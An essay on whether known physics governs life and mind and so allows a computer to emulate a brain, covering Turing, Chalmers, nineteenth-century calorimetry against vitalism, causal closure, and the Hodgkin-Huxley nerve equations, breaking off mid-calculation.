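# Does known physics extend to all of life and mind, and could a computer then simulate a mind?

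## The argument and its steps

Physicists know which particles and forces make up ordinary matter, and living bodies, including brains, consist of ordinary matter. Many scientists and philosophers therefore argue that if the brain obeys known laws, and a computer can calculate what follows from those laws, then a computer could simulate a brain. They also argue that the simulation would think as the brain does, and that engineers could go on to build machines that think better than people. The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing, the mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, presented a version of it on the BBC in 1951. Some objectors hold that the brain does things no computer can calculate. Others accept that a computer could simulate a brain but deny that the simulation would have a mind.

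The inference has six steps:

1. Known physics has accounted for the parts of life and mind that scientists have studied closely.
2. So known physics probably governs the rest of life and mind.
3. The laws of known physics are computable.
4. So a computer can in principle reproduce what a brain does.
5. So a computer can have a mind.
6. So superintelligence is possible.

Steps 1 and 3 are premises and need their own evidence. Step 2 is an induction from step 1, so it could be wrong even if every study behind step 1 is right. Steps 4, 5 and 6 are deductive, but each needs an additional premise that the list leaves out, and much of the dispute about machine minds is about those unstated premises.

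### From the studied cases to the whole brain

Known physics means the laws that experiments have established so far. For everyday conditions, those laws are the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. The Standard Model covers the known particles and every known force except gravity. The same equations hold for electrons in a glass of water and in a neuron. In *Physics in 100 Years* (2015), the physicist Frank Wilczek argues for the name "Core Theory" and writes that experimenters have tested its equations far more accurately, and under far more extreme conditions, than chemistry or biology require. He expects physicists to add to the theory without overturning its core.

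Someone could accept all of that record about matter in general and still suspect that living matter behaves differently, so step 1 also needs evidence from living things. Researchers have tested it by taking heat measurements on living bodies and by computing nerve impulses and cells from equations.

Step 2 extends the record to everything in the brain that nobody has checked. Philosophers usually discuss a related thesis, causal closure, which holds that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. For example, closure implies that when a woman raises her arm, nerve signals and muscle chemistry are enough to lift it, and no non-physical wish is needed. Closure does not imply that everything is physical. The encyclopedia article *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain* points out that a non-physical realm could exist alongside the physical one, as long as it ran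 independently.

According to the philosopher David Papineau, whose account is summarised in the blog post *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism*, the evidence for closure built up over centuries and became overwhelming only in the middle of the twentieth century. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* rejects the idea that the laws of physics entail closure. It also raises problems for the inductive argument for closure, drawing on the view that fundamental physics contains no causation. This second objection does little to weaken step 2, because a programmer who wants to simulate a brain needs equations for how its state changes, and those equations need not mention causes. An unknown force acting in neurons would do far more damage, so searches for unknown particles and forces are the test of step 2.

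A new law that applied only to complicated wholes would also break it. Philosophers discuss this possibility as emergence, which can be weak or strong. A weakly emergent pattern follows from the laws of the parts, even if it is hard to derive. In the Game of Life, a grid whose squares switch on and off by a few fixed rules, small shapes called gliders move across the grid. Gliders are not written into the rules, but anyone can deduce them by applying the rules. A strongly emergent property or power does not follow from the laws of the parts. If atoms inside a living cell moved in ways that the laws for atoms elsewhere rule out, merely because they were in the cell, the cell would have a strongly emergent power.

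The philosopher David Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, counts consciousness as the one clear case of strong emergence and knows of no compelling evidence for any other. He distinguishes emergent qualities from emergent behaviour. If the emergent behaviour included atoms moving in new ways, step 2 would fail, and step 4 probably would too. An emergent quality, such as a feeling that accompanied the atoms' ordinary motion but moved nothing itself, would be a problem only for step 5.

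Even on Chalmers's view, experience supervenes on the brain, meaning that experience cannot differ without some difference in the brain. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates supervenience with two tables, which cannot differ in solidity without differing in atomic structure. Chalmers thinks that duplicating a person's brain state would duplicate the person's experience, because a law of nature connects the two, although nobody could deduce the experience from the physics.

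Living things can obey the laws of physics even if no one can derive them from those laws. In *Four Big Questions with Pretty Good Answers*, Wilczek says that the laws will never yield, even in principle, the mechanism of the cell cycle (the sequence in which a cell grows and divides) or the rhetoric of the Gettysburg Address. This is compatible with step 2, because the laws determine how a given state changes, but cells and speeches also depend on accidents of history, not all of which the laws determine. Simulating a particular brain therefore requires a measurement of that brain as well as the laws.

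### From the laws to a simulation

A quantity is computable if a finite step-by-step procedure can calculate it to any desired accuracy. For example, π is computable because a short program can produce as many of its digits as required. The standard model of such procedures is the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. A universal Turing machine can run the program of any other Turing machine.

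People often cite the Church-Turing thesis to support step 3, but this is usually a mistake because the thesis does not cover physical systems such as rivers and neurons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Church-Turing Thesis* states it as the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, explain that Turing and the logician Alonzo Church had in mind the rote arithmetic done by human clerks, whose job title was "computer".

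The physical Church-Turing thesis, the one that bears on brains, is the claim that a universal computer can simulate every physical process to any desired accuracy. If it is true, a program could, for instance, track the planets' orbits as closely as anyone liked. Copeland and Shagrir review challenges to the thesis from relativity, quantum mechanics and elsewhere, and conclude that it is an open empirical hypothesis.

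Step 3 is more modest, because it covers only the laws already known. In *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson distinguishes whether present methods can simulate present physics from whether there is any physical process that a Turing machine cannot simulate. He thinks the answer to one implies hardly anything about the other. The test of step 3 is whether any equations in the known laws have uncomputable solutions. Finding such an equation would not settle whether a computer can simulate a brain, because the equation might describe a situation that never arises in one.

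Given steps 2 and 3, step 4 follows if the brain is a finite physical system and somebody can supply its starting state. The result can be described as a simulation or, more specifically, an emulation. A simulation is a computation whose states track those of another system, as the numbers in a weather model track the pressure over the Atlantic. A brain emulation is a simulation of the brain's internal processes detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour approximately. An emulated chess player would have to play like the original, with the same favourite openings and typical blunders, but would not have to match the original's every move.

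Step 4 can be true even if step 2 is false. If an unknown force acted in neurons and obeyed a computable law, programmers would have to learn the law and add it to the program. Step 4 would be false if neurons contained a process that no computer could simulate, so claims about quantum effects in the brain are relevant to step 4.

Step 4 depends on the words "in principle", which separate what a computer could ever do from what it could do in a practical amount of time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) gives the example of a laptop that would take decades to do what a supercomputer can do in minutes, and a calculator that could never do some of the laptop's tasks. An ordinary computer can do any simulation that a quantum computer can, as Aaronson notes, but it may need exponentially longer. If brains turned out to rely on quantum computation,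 step 4 would still hold, but emulating a person on ordinary hardware might be infeasible. Work on the worm and the fly whose nervous systems biologists have mapped shows how far emulation has got in practice.

### Behaviour, understanding and experience

The word "mind" in step 5 covers behaviour, understanding and experience. Suppose that programmers emulate a man drinking coffee and make the simulated coffee too hot. If the emulation has the same behaviour as the man, it puts the cup down and complains. To have the same understanding, the word "hot" must mean something to it, as it does to the man but not to a thermometer. To have the same experience, it must also feel its tongue burn. Step 4 establishes that the emulation would behave like the man, but leaves open whether it would understand or feel anything.

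The argument also has to add that a system which reproduces the brain's workings closely enough instantiates a mind. To instantiate a property is to have it. A puddle instantiates wetness, while a line of code reading "wet = true" only represents it. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, the philosopher John Searle finds it obvious that a computer could simulate the brain's operations, but he denies that running a program is enough for a mind. He therefore accepts step 4 and rejects step 5. The test for step 5 is whether a simulated brain would be conscious.

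Superintelligence, in step 6, means a system far more capable than any human at intellectual work. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, describes it as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Step 6 does not depend on step 5, because a machine that out-reasoned every scientist while experiencing nothing would still be superintelligent by this definition. Step 6 does require that human intelligence be well below the highest level possible. Emulation does not guarantee this, because copying a brain more faithfully does not make the copy more intelligent. Step 6 could also be true if all the earlier steps were false, because engineers might reach superintelligence without copying a brain. The way to test step 6 is therefore to look at AI systems that do not copy a brain.

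### Turing, Chalmers and Hutter

Turing gave his version of the argument in the talk *Can Digital Computers Think?* on 15 May 1951. He started from universality, the idea that a digital computer can replace any machine that takes in data and prints out results, because a programmer can make it calculate what the other machine would print. He concluded that if real brains are "a sort of machine", a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain.

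Turing listed assumptions that a critic could reasonably challenge. One was that the brain's behaviour can be predicted by calculation, and he admitted that nobody knew how to do the calculation. He also reported the astronomer Arthur Eddington's argument that the indeterminacy principle of quantum mechanics makes such a prediction impossible even in theory. Turing did not answer Eddington directly, but later in the talk, when discussing free will, he suggested connecting a computer to a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. This suggestion could be developed into a reply, because a machine with a source of chance need only do each thing a brain might do with the right probability, without predicting which one the brain will do. Aaronson's definition of the physical Church-Turing thesis allows for this by requiring simulation "at least probabilistically".

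The remaining assumptions concerned feasibility. Turing guessed that imitating a brain would take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer, one of the first electronic computers. He compared the programmer to a man on a desert island who wants to write a treatise on family life on Mars, but cannot get enough paper and would not know what to write if he could. Turing thought that not knowing what to write was the more fundamental difficulty, but he still believed that somebody would find the program. He also worried that a machine that could think might think more intelligently than people, which is step 6. He was less definite about step 5, saying at one point in the talk that a computer that imitates a brain "will also be a brain" and at another that calling the imitation thinking is briefer but "less accurate".

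Chalmers's version, the emulation argument, has three premises: the human brain is a machine, people will have the capacity to emulate it within centuries, and if they emulate it, there will be AI (a system at least as intelligent as an average human). He concludes that there will be AI within centuries, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents people from using that capacity.

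Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing from biology that every organ appears to consist of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways, and that the brain is no exception. For the second, he relies on the claims that computers can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely, and that simulating a machine's microphysics is enough to emulate it. The first claim is close to step 3, and he does not argue for it there. Together, the two claims would show only that emulating the brain is possible in principle, whereas the premise says that people will become able to do it, so the argument also depends on steady progress in science and technology. *The Singularity: A Reply* allows until the end of this century for simulating single cells and their connections, another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout, and a third century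 for the body and its surroundings. Chalmers calls these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". The third premise is nearly true by definition, since an emulation approximately reproduces human behaviour and he counts that as AI.

Chalmers sorts the objections by the premise they attack. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that humans are more than machines. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine could emulate human thought. Searle and Ned Block argued that an emulation might lack a mind. Chalmers answers Lucas, Dreyfus and Penrose that an AI need not be a conventional computer: if the brain exploits some non-computable process, engineers might build a device that exploits it too. He sets Searle and Block aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. Both replies work, but the first gives up step 4, the claim about computers, to save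 the claim about artificial intelligence, and the second leaves step 5 undefended. Chalmers defends step 5 elsewhere in the paper, arguing that a system with the brain's internal computational structure would also have its inner life. The objection he takes most seriously is a strong dualism on which something non-physical acts on the brain. He sees little evidence for it but does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

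Some critics of the paper objected that intelligence depends on a body or a culture as well as a brain. *The Singularity: A Reply* answers that programmers can simulate those too. That seems possible in principle, though it requires more computation.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) assumes "without further argument" that a powerful enough computer could simulate every physical process of interest, including the human mind and body. This is the physical Church-Turing thesis in full strength. It makes steps 1 and 2 unnecessary, because if everything in nature is computable, it doesn't matter whether the brain runs on known physics. The physicist David Deutsch, in an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin School (2012), reaches the same conclusion with more confidence. He writes that artificial general intelligence "must be possible" because the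 universality of computation follows from the known laws of physics. But Deutsch still needs step 2, because his argument applies to the brain only if those laws govern it.

Hutter says that his assumption is seldom essential and that he could weaken it. That is reasonable for his own subject, which is what a society of superintelligent programs might be like. But the claim that an ordinary digital computer could reproduce a human brain depends on the assumption, and support for the assumption has to come from physics and from measurements on living things.

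## Heat measurements on living bodies, and the search for laws special to life

In the first half of the nineteenth century, many physiologists believed that a vital force acted in living bodies alongside the ordinary forces of chemistry and physics. A corpse has the same ingredients as a living body, yet it goes cold and rots, so they supposed that something had kept the ingredients in order and left at death. The German chemist Justus von Liebig thought that this force kept the tissues from decomposing, and that the body could also use some of it to move the limbs.

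Measurements of body heat first let physiologists test the idea with numbers. An animal takes in oxygen and gives off carbon dioxide and water, as a fire does. If slow burning is the only source of its warmth, it should give off as much heat as the same fuel would in a furnace. In 1823 the physicist César Despretz won a French Academy prize for an essay on the question. According to the physiologist Graham Lusk's *The Elements of the Science of Nutrition*, Despretz could account for only 74 to 90 per cent of the heat his animals gave off. Despretz attributed the rest to food, friction and the motion of the blood. Lusk blames faulty method, though a vitalist could have explained the gap by the vital force.

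Hermann von Helmholtz attacked the vital force in an 1847 essay on the conservation of energy, which he called "force". He started from the principle that no machine can do work forever without using something up. He showed that when bodies attract or repel each other with forces that depend only on distance, the sum of their energy of motion and stored energy stays constant. If a horse could turn a mill with a vital force produced without using anything up, the horse would be a perpetual motion machine. Late in life, Helmholtz said that the vitalism of the physician Georg Ernst Stahl had treated every living body as one.

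The weak point is that engineers had learned the impossibility of perpetual motion only from machines, and Helmholtz saw that animals needed a separate check. Relying on Despretz and Pierre Dulong, he concluded in the essay that food yields approximately as much heat as animals give out. This was generous, since up to a quarter of the heat was unaccounted for. His principle also allowed for a vital force, as long as that force obeyed it. According to a reader's comment on *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism*, supporters of energy conservation at first treated vital force as another form of energy, convertible into heat and motion, and only later concluded that it did not exist.

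### The calorimeters

Max Rubner, a physiologist trained in Munich, began by working out how much energy a body can get from its food. He burned 100 grams of dried muscle meat in a calorimeter, a device for measuring heat, and it gave off 534.5 Calories. (These are the large calories of food labels, each enough to warm a kilogram of water by one degree Celsius.) A dog gets less energy from the same meat because some remains in its urine and faeces. Rubner burned those too, subtracted about 130 Calories for them and 5 for some smaller effects, and arrived at 400.

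With figures like these he could calculate how much heat an animal produced from its waste and its breath. Lusk gives the example of a fasting man living off his own tissues. The man's body released 24.98 Calories from protein for each gram of nitrogen he excreted, and 12.3 Calories from fat for each gram of carbon he breathed out from burning it. He lost 11.33 grams of nitrogen and 169.95 grams of carbon from fat, which comes to 283 plus 2,091, or 2,374 Calories.

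Rubner then built a calorimeter in his own laboratory at Marburg, large enough for a dog to live in. It measured the dog's heat directly, while a respiration apparatus collected the gases he needed for the calculation. His results, published in 1894, covered 45 days. During one twelve-day run on meat and fat, he calculated 3,985 Calories and measured 3,958. The largest gap was 3 per cent, during a two-day fast, when he calculated 1,091 Calories and measured 1,057. Averaged by diet, the gaps ranged from 0.4 to 1.4 per cent.

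This result ruled out any vital force that supplied a noticeable share of the body's energy. A conserved vital energy could still have existed if the amount in the dogs happened to stay constant, whether they ate or fasted. But then it would have added nothing to the energy they got from food.

The American chemist Wilbur Atwater and the physicist Edward Rosa built a chamber at Wesleyan University in Connecticut to measure the heat given off by a person inside. It held about five cubic metres of air, and cold water ran through pipes inside it to carry off the heat. If ten kilograms of water warmed by 12.54 degrees, it had absorbed 125.4 Calories. To stop heat leaking through the walls, an assistant kept the surrounding air within a few thousandths of a degree of the inner wall's temperature. *A New Respiration Calorimeter and Experiments on the Conservation of Energy* describes how Atwater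 and Rosa first tested the chamber on heat sources they understood. They measured almost exactly the heat supplied by electricity, and in nine tests with a burning alcohol lamp they measured 99.9 per cent of the expected heat.

In January 1898 a man moved in for four days. He ate beef, bread, milk, cereal and ginger snaps, and spent most of the time reading and sleeping. The chamber was so sensitive that the observer outside could tell from the instruments when he turned over in bed. The average daily account ran as follows:

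| Item | Calories a day |
|---|---|
| Energy in the food | 2,717 |
| Left unburned in the faeces | −142 |
| Left unburned in the urine | −149 |
| Stored as body fat | −171 |
| Released from body protein | +20 |
| Heat expected | 2,275 |
| Heat measured | 2,310 |

The man gave off 35 Calories more than expected, or 1.5 per cent, which is about the energy in nine grams of sugar. In an earlier experiment, in which the subject pedalled a stationary bicycle connected to a dynamo, the measured heat was 2.7 per cent less than expected. A hidden source of energy should have raised both results, so the opposite signs suggest ordinary measurement error. Atwater and Rosa thought it was perhaps unwarranted to claim that they had completely demonstrated conservation of energy in the human body, but they considered themselves reasonably near to it. In their later experiments they accounted for about 99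 per cent of the energy.

*A Respiration Calorimeter with Appliances for the Direct Determination of Oxygen* (Atwater and Benedict, 1905) described an improved calorimeter that also measured the oxygen a subject used. Atwater had completed more than 500 energy-balance experiments by the time he died in 1907, according to the biographical page *Wilbur Olin Atwater (1844-1907)*.

Francis Benedict used the chamber to test whether thinking changes how much heat the body produces. In each of 22 trials, a Wesleyan student took a mid-year examination inside it, and on a later day spent the same length of time there copying plain text, so that the muscular work of writing would be equal. Benedict (1910), in *The Influence of Mental and Muscular Work on Nutritive Processes*, gives averages of 98.8 Calories an hour for the examinations and 98.4 for the copying. Some students said the chamber turned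 cold and then warm, though its temperature varied by only two or three hundredths of a degree.

Oxygen consumption rose more than heat did, by about 5 per cent, but Benedict saw practically no difference between the two conditions. He had good reason not to make much of the oxygen figure, because physiologists could not yet get the chemical and direct measurements to agree over periods as short as an hour. Anyone who believed that thought uses a special kind of energy might have taken the figure as evidence that fuel had burned without producing heat. Twenty years later, Benedict and his wife, Cornelia Golay Benedict, tested six people doing mental arithmetic, such as multiplying 43 by 87. Time's *National Academy* reported their conclusion that half a peanut would fuel an hour of Einstein's hardest thinking.

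The German psychiatrist Hans Berger searched for a form of energy special to the mind. Caeira, Caboclo and de Paola (2023), in *An appraisal to Hans Berger by the time of his 150th birthday*, trace his interest to a riding accident that nearly killed him in 1892. His sister, many miles away, was rumoured to have sensed at that moment that he was in danger, and Berger resolved to find out how telepathy worked. He adopted the psychologist Alfred Lehmann's idea that the brain turns its fuel into heat, electricity and "P-energy", or psychic energy. He measured the temperature of the cortex with mercury thermometers during brain operations, and in 1910 he estimated that at most about 0.05 watts could be left over for mental work. He never detected P-energy, but his attempts to measure the brain's electrical energy led him to the electroencephalogram, which records brain waves from the scalp.

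The heat experiments were coarse compared with Berger's figure. The 35 surplus Calories in Atwater and Rosa's account amount to 1.7 watts, more than thirty times Berger's upper limit. A single nerve impulse uses less than a billionth of a joule, so a hidden supply of one watt could power more than a billion impulses every second without the calorimeter detecting it. The experiments ruled out a vital force that heats the body or drives its muscles, but not a slight influence on which nerve cells fire.

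### Predictions of new laws

Later vitalists no longer expected life to add energy. In 1891 the German embryologist Hans Driesch separated the two cells of a newly divided sea urchin egg and found that each grew into a complete, smaller larva. He argued that no machine could do this, since half a machine does not rebuild the whole, and he credited a non-physical agent he called entelechy. In his account entelechy only held back or released chemical reactions that were already possible, so no heat measurement could have revealed it. In the following decades logical empiricist philosophers rejected entelechy because nobody had confirmed any law about what it does, though they accepted atoms, which were also unseen, because laws about them had been confirmed.

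The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad also rejected entelechy, but he thought two possibilities remained. Either the laws of the parts explain living things, or life is strongly emergent and organisms obey additional laws of their own. Broad was one of the British emergentists, a line of philosophers going back to John Stuart Mill. In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), he argued that, as far as anyone knew, even chemistry might need such laws. In his example, a person could know everything about silver and chlorine separately and still be unable to deduce the properties of silver chloride.

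Quantum mechanics soon undermined Broad's chemical example. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London applied the new theory to two hydrogen atoms and derived the bond that holds them together as a molecule. Their first calculation gave about two thirds of the measured strength, and later ones closed the gap without a law that applied only to molecules. Broad's other example fared better. He imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who could work out the structure of an ammonia molecule but could not predict what ammonia smells like. Quantum chemistry does not address that. In Chalmers's terms, the smell would be an emergent quality, while the chemical bond was a test of emergent behaviour.

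The next predictions came from physicists who had helped to build quantum mechanics or had grown up with it. Niels Bohr, who did not believe in a vital force, suggested in his 1932 Copenhagen lecture "Light and Life" that biology might have to take life as a basic fact, as atomic physics takes the quantum, because of a limit on observation. To find out what every atom in an animal is doing, an experimenter would have to disturb the animal so much that it would die. A full atomic description and being alive would then be complementary, like the wave and particle descriptions of light, and no experiment could show both at once.

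The physicist Max Delbrück heard the lecture and moved into biology, hoping to find the paradox that Bohr's idea implied. He chose to study the simplest living thing he could find, a virus that enters a bacterium and, about half an hour later, bursts out as a hundred or more copies. As late as 1949, he told colleagues that biology might uncover facts that atomic physics could not explain, but the paradox never appeared. In 1953, James Watson, who had trained in Delbrück's circle, and Francis Crick proposed that DNA consists of two matching strands, so that each can serve as a template for a copy of the other. Their proposal explained inheritance with ordinary chemical bonds. By 1962, Bohr had backed away from his proposal.

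In *What Is Life?* (1944), Erwin Schrödinger argued that averaging over atoms could not explain how reliably genes are inherited. Most of the regularity in everyday physics comes from averaging over huge numbers of atoms. A law of this kind that concerns n atoms typically has a relative error of about 1/√n, which is 0.1 per cent for a million atoms and 3 per cent for a thousand. Schrödinger reckoned that the part of a gene that a mutation changes contains only about a thousand atoms, yet the Habsburg family passed on its protruding lip for centuries with hardly an error. He proposed that the gene is an "aperiodic crystal", a solid whose atoms do not repeat in a regular pattern and so can hold a code, and he expected living matter to involve "other laws of physics" in addition to the known ones.

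Schrödinger was right that genes carry a code, but wrong to suggest that life involves new laws of physics. The bonds that Heitler and London had explained are strong enough to keep a molecule in one arrangement at body temperature, so a gene can be stable without averaging over many atoms. Schrödinger made this point himself in his book, and by the last chapter he was describing his new principle as quantum theory over again.

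Another physicist, Walter Elsasser, proposed the most cautious version of the idea that life has its own laws. In *The Physical Foundation of Biology* (1958), he accepted that quantum mechanics holds for every atom in an organism but argued that organisms also follow laws of their own, which he called biotonic. A cell's atoms can be arranged in so many ways that no two cells are identical, so physicists can never collect a batch of identical cells on which to test a statistical prediction. Elsasser thought this left room for biotonic laws that could operate without contradicting physics. He also doubted that an egg cell could store all the information an embryo needs. Biologists have since traced a great deal of development to genes that switch one another on and off, and nobody has found a biotonic law. But a law that never contradicts physics in any testable case is hard to refute, so the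 failure to find one is weaker evidence against such laws than Delbrück's failure to find his paradox.

### The step to causal closure

Papineau uses this history to argue for causal closure in "The Rise of Physicalism" (2001). He points out that for two centuries physics gave no grounds for closure. Newton's laws specify how a body responds to forces but not how many kinds of force there are, so an eighteenth-century Newtonian could add vital and mental forces to the list. Conservation of energy limited what such forces could do but did not rule them out.

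On his account, two later developments turned opinion against special vital and mental forces. Physicists kept finding that apparently special forces, such as friction and chemical attraction, came from a few basic ones, which suggested that vital and mental forces would too. Then, in the first half of the twentieth century, biochemists and physiologists studied processes inside cells in detail and found no movement that required an extra force. Gualtiero Piccinini's post *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism* describes the history as quick and in places openly speculative. Errors in the dates need not undermine the argument, which depends on how often people looked inside living things and what they found.

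Many philosophers have argued directly from the conservation of energy to closure. They say that if a non-physical mind moved matter in the brain, it would create energy, which would violate conservation. Pitts (2019), in *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation*, traces this argument from Leibniz in the 1690s to Daniel Dennett and concludes that it begs the question.

A short calculation shows why. A particle of mass m moves along a line at speed v, with potential energy V that depends on its position x and perhaps also on the time t. Its total energy is E = ½mv² + V(x, t), so dE/dt = v(m dv/dt + ∂V/∂x) + ∂V/∂t. The bracket is zero by Newton's second law, which leaves dE/dt = ∂V/∂t. Energy therefore stays constant if V does not depend on time. Suppose a woman decides to raise her arm at three o'clock, and her soul then pushes on a charged atom in her brain. The push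 makes V depend on time, so the atom's energy changes at the rate ∂V/∂t.

Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that energy is conserved if the laws of physics are the same at all times. Pitts stresses that the converse also holds, so energy is not conserved if the laws change over time. A soul that acts in a body today but did not act there 500 years ago would make the laws differ between those times. Someone who believes in souls should therefore expect energy not to be conserved in brains, and anyone who insists that it must be is simply denying that souls act.

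A mind could also act without creating energy. In a 2006 article on conservation and physicalism, Barbara Montero argues that energy conservation does not rule out dualism even if every cause must transfer energy, since a mind might have its own energy that counts toward the total. Broad had already pointed out that a pendulum's string constantly changes the weight's direction without giving it energy, and suggested that a mind might guide nerve signals in a similar way. But the string also pulls on the ceiling. Momentum is conserved too, so a mind that deflected atoms would need something to push against, or it would violate conservation of momentum.

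The best reply to Pitts and Montero is to drop the claim that physics forbids such influence and ask whether anyone has observed it. Pitts considers that the more interesting question, but a different argument that belongs to neuroscience. He also quotes the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield, who notes that the energy gains or losses in the brain might be very small, but says the dualist must show that they would be. The heat experiments could detect such gains or losses only if they were about a watt or more.

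Pitts, who does not defend dualism, found a stronger objection in general relativity. Einstein's equations tie the curvature of spacetime to the energy and momentum of everything in it, and the mathematics of curvature requires the two sides to balance at every point. An outside influence would upset that balance. In the simplest case, where a single number at each place and time represents the mind's influence, Pitts calculates that the number must be the same everywhere and always. A human mind does not act equally at all places and times, so its influence must be zero. The result is weaker for more complicated models of the influence, so it is well short of a proof.

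### How far the record can be extended

The case for closure therefore rests on induction, and the strength of an induction depends on what the alternatives predicted. Suppose someone gives a 50 per cent probability to closure, 30 per cent to the hypothesis that all living things draw on a vital energy, and 20 per cent to the hypothesis that a special law acts only in conscious brains. A chemist then measures the heat from a vat of growing yeast and finds that it matches the energy released by the sugar.

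She thinks this result had a 90 per cent chance of occurring under closure and a 10 per cent chance under vital energy. Under the law for conscious brains it also had a 90 per cent chance, because yeast has no brain. By Bayes's theorem she multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the result, which gives 0.45, 0.03 and 0.18, and divides each by their sum, 0.66. Repeating the calculation for further yeast experiments gives these values:

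| Hypothesis | At the start | After one test | After two | After very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | 50% | 68.2% | 71.1% | 71.4% |
| Vital energy in all life | 30% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| A law only in conscious brains | 20% | 27.3% | 28.4% | 28.6% |

The chemist's yeast measurements make both closure and the brain law more probable, and vital energy less probable. However many she takes, the odds between closure and the brain law stay at five to two. To change those odds, she needs a test whose result is more likely under one of them than the other. If a measurement inside a conscious brain had a 90 per cent chance of matching physics under closure and a 30 per cent chance under the brain law, a match would raise the probability of closure from 71.4 to 88 per cent. Atwater's subjects were conscious, so his experiments count against a brain law that delivers several watts, but hardly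 at all against one that works with less. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations for the nerve impulse come closer to testing the brain law, although the nerve they studied came from a squid.

A defender of closure can fairly answer that the hypotheses are not as separate as they appear in the table. People who believe in a special law for conscious brains usually do so because they hold a broader view, like Broad's, that new laws appear as matter becomes more organised. That view also gave reason to expect new laws for molecules and cells, and none turned up. This should lower confidence that there is a new law for brains, and so justify giving the third hypothesis a starting probability well below 20 per cent. The reply has no force against someone who thinks consciousness is unlike everything else in nature and never expected chemistry or heredity to need new laws. Chalmers holds a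 view of that kind, though the law he proposes need not affect how atoms move.

Physicists have also confidently extended well-tested laws and been wrong. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's laws to attribute irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he predicted. He later proposed another unseen planet to explain a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but there was none. Mercury's oval path rotates by 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's laws predict, which Einstein explained in 1915 with general relativity. The planet travels through more than 500 million seconds of arc in a century, so general relativity explained a discrepancy of less than one part in ten million. Agreement to within 1 per cent in a calorimeter therefore cannot rule out a new law.

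The failure with atoms was much larger. According to the mechanics and electromagnetism of 1911, an electron circling a nucleus should radiate away its energy and fall into the nucleus within about a hundred-billionth of a second. Atoms do last, so physicists had to replace the laws.

Both failures happened when physicists applied a law outside the conditions in which they had tested it, to stronger gravity for Mercury and to far smaller sizes for the atom. A brain is ordinary by those measures. It is warm and wet, and its atoms move at the same speeds as those in a cup of tea, conditions that chemists have studied thoroughly. A new law for brains would have to depend on how the atoms are organised, and no known force works like that. But emergentists say that organisation makes the difference, so tests on water and simple molecules cannot settle the matter, and the most relevant evidence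 has to come from living nerve cells.

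## The nerve impulse and the minimal cell, computed from equations

The voltage inside a resting nerve fibre is about 65 millivolts lower than outside. When the nerve fires, the inside becomes positive for about a millisecond, then recovers, and this change travels along the fibre as a nerve impulse. In 1952, the Cambridge physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley calculated the shape and speed of the impulse from equations. Biologists have since tried to do the same for a whole living cell, and have got furthest with a bacterium that has few genes beyond those it needs to live. How strongly either calculation supports the view that living matter follows known physics depends on where the numbers in the equations came from.

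### The squid's nerve

Hodgkin and Huxley worked on the giant nerve fibre that a squid uses to escape danger, which is about half a millimetre wide, thick enough to hold wires. Sodium and potassium ions (charged atoms) change the voltage when they cross the fibre's membrane, and the voltage changes how easily they cross, so it is hard to tell cause from effect.

The voltage clamp, which Hodgkin adapted from the work of Kenneth Cole and George Marmont, solves this problem. One wire inside the fibre measures the voltage, and an amplifier feeds in as much current as it takes to hold the voltage at a chosen value. The amplifier's current matches the current that the ions carry, so the experimenter can read the ionic current from the amplifier. The wires also keep a whole stretch of membrane at one voltage, so no impulse can travel along it (Brown, 2022, *A companion guide to the Hodgkin-Huxley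 papers*).

When Hodgkin and Huxley raised the voltage and held it there, sodium rushed into the fibre but stopped within a few milliseconds. Potassium began to flow out later and kept flowing. To separate the two currents, they replaced the sodium in the surrounding seawater with choline, which hardly crosses the membrane.

In *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction* (1952), Hodgkin and Huxley combined the currents in one equation. With modern signs, it is:

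C dV/dt = −120 m³h (V − 50) − 36 n⁴ (V + 77) − 0.3 (V + 54.4)

V is the voltage in millivolts, t is the time in milliseconds, and C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, about 1 microfarad per square centimetre. The three terms on the right are the currents of sodium, potassium and a small leak of other ions. Each term multiplies a conductance, which measures how easily the ions cross, by the difference between V and the voltage at which their net flow would stop. For sodium, that voltage is +50 millivolts, which drives the ions out of the fibre as fast as they drift in from the higher concentration outside.

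The gating variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1. Hodgkin and Huxley imagined that each potassium route through the membrane has four gates, each open with probability n. Potassium gets through only if all four are open, which has probability n⁴. A sodium route has three gates, each open with probability m, and a plug that is out of the way with probability h. The gates move according to equations such as

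dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

where α is the rate at which closed gates open and β is the rate at which open gates close. Both rates depend on the voltage. The equations for m and h have the same form, with their own rates.

Suppose that a brief shock raises the voltage from −65 to −50 millivolts. The gates have not had time to move, so they keep their resting values of m = 0.0529, h = 0.596 and n = 0.3177. The currents, in microamperes per square centimetre, are then:

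| Ion | Conductance | Voltage difference | Current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 120 × 0.0529³ × 0.596 = 0.0106 | −50 − 50 = −100 | −1.06 (inward) |
| Potassium | 36 × 0.3177⁴ = 0.3667 | −50 + 77 = 27 | 9.90 (outward) |
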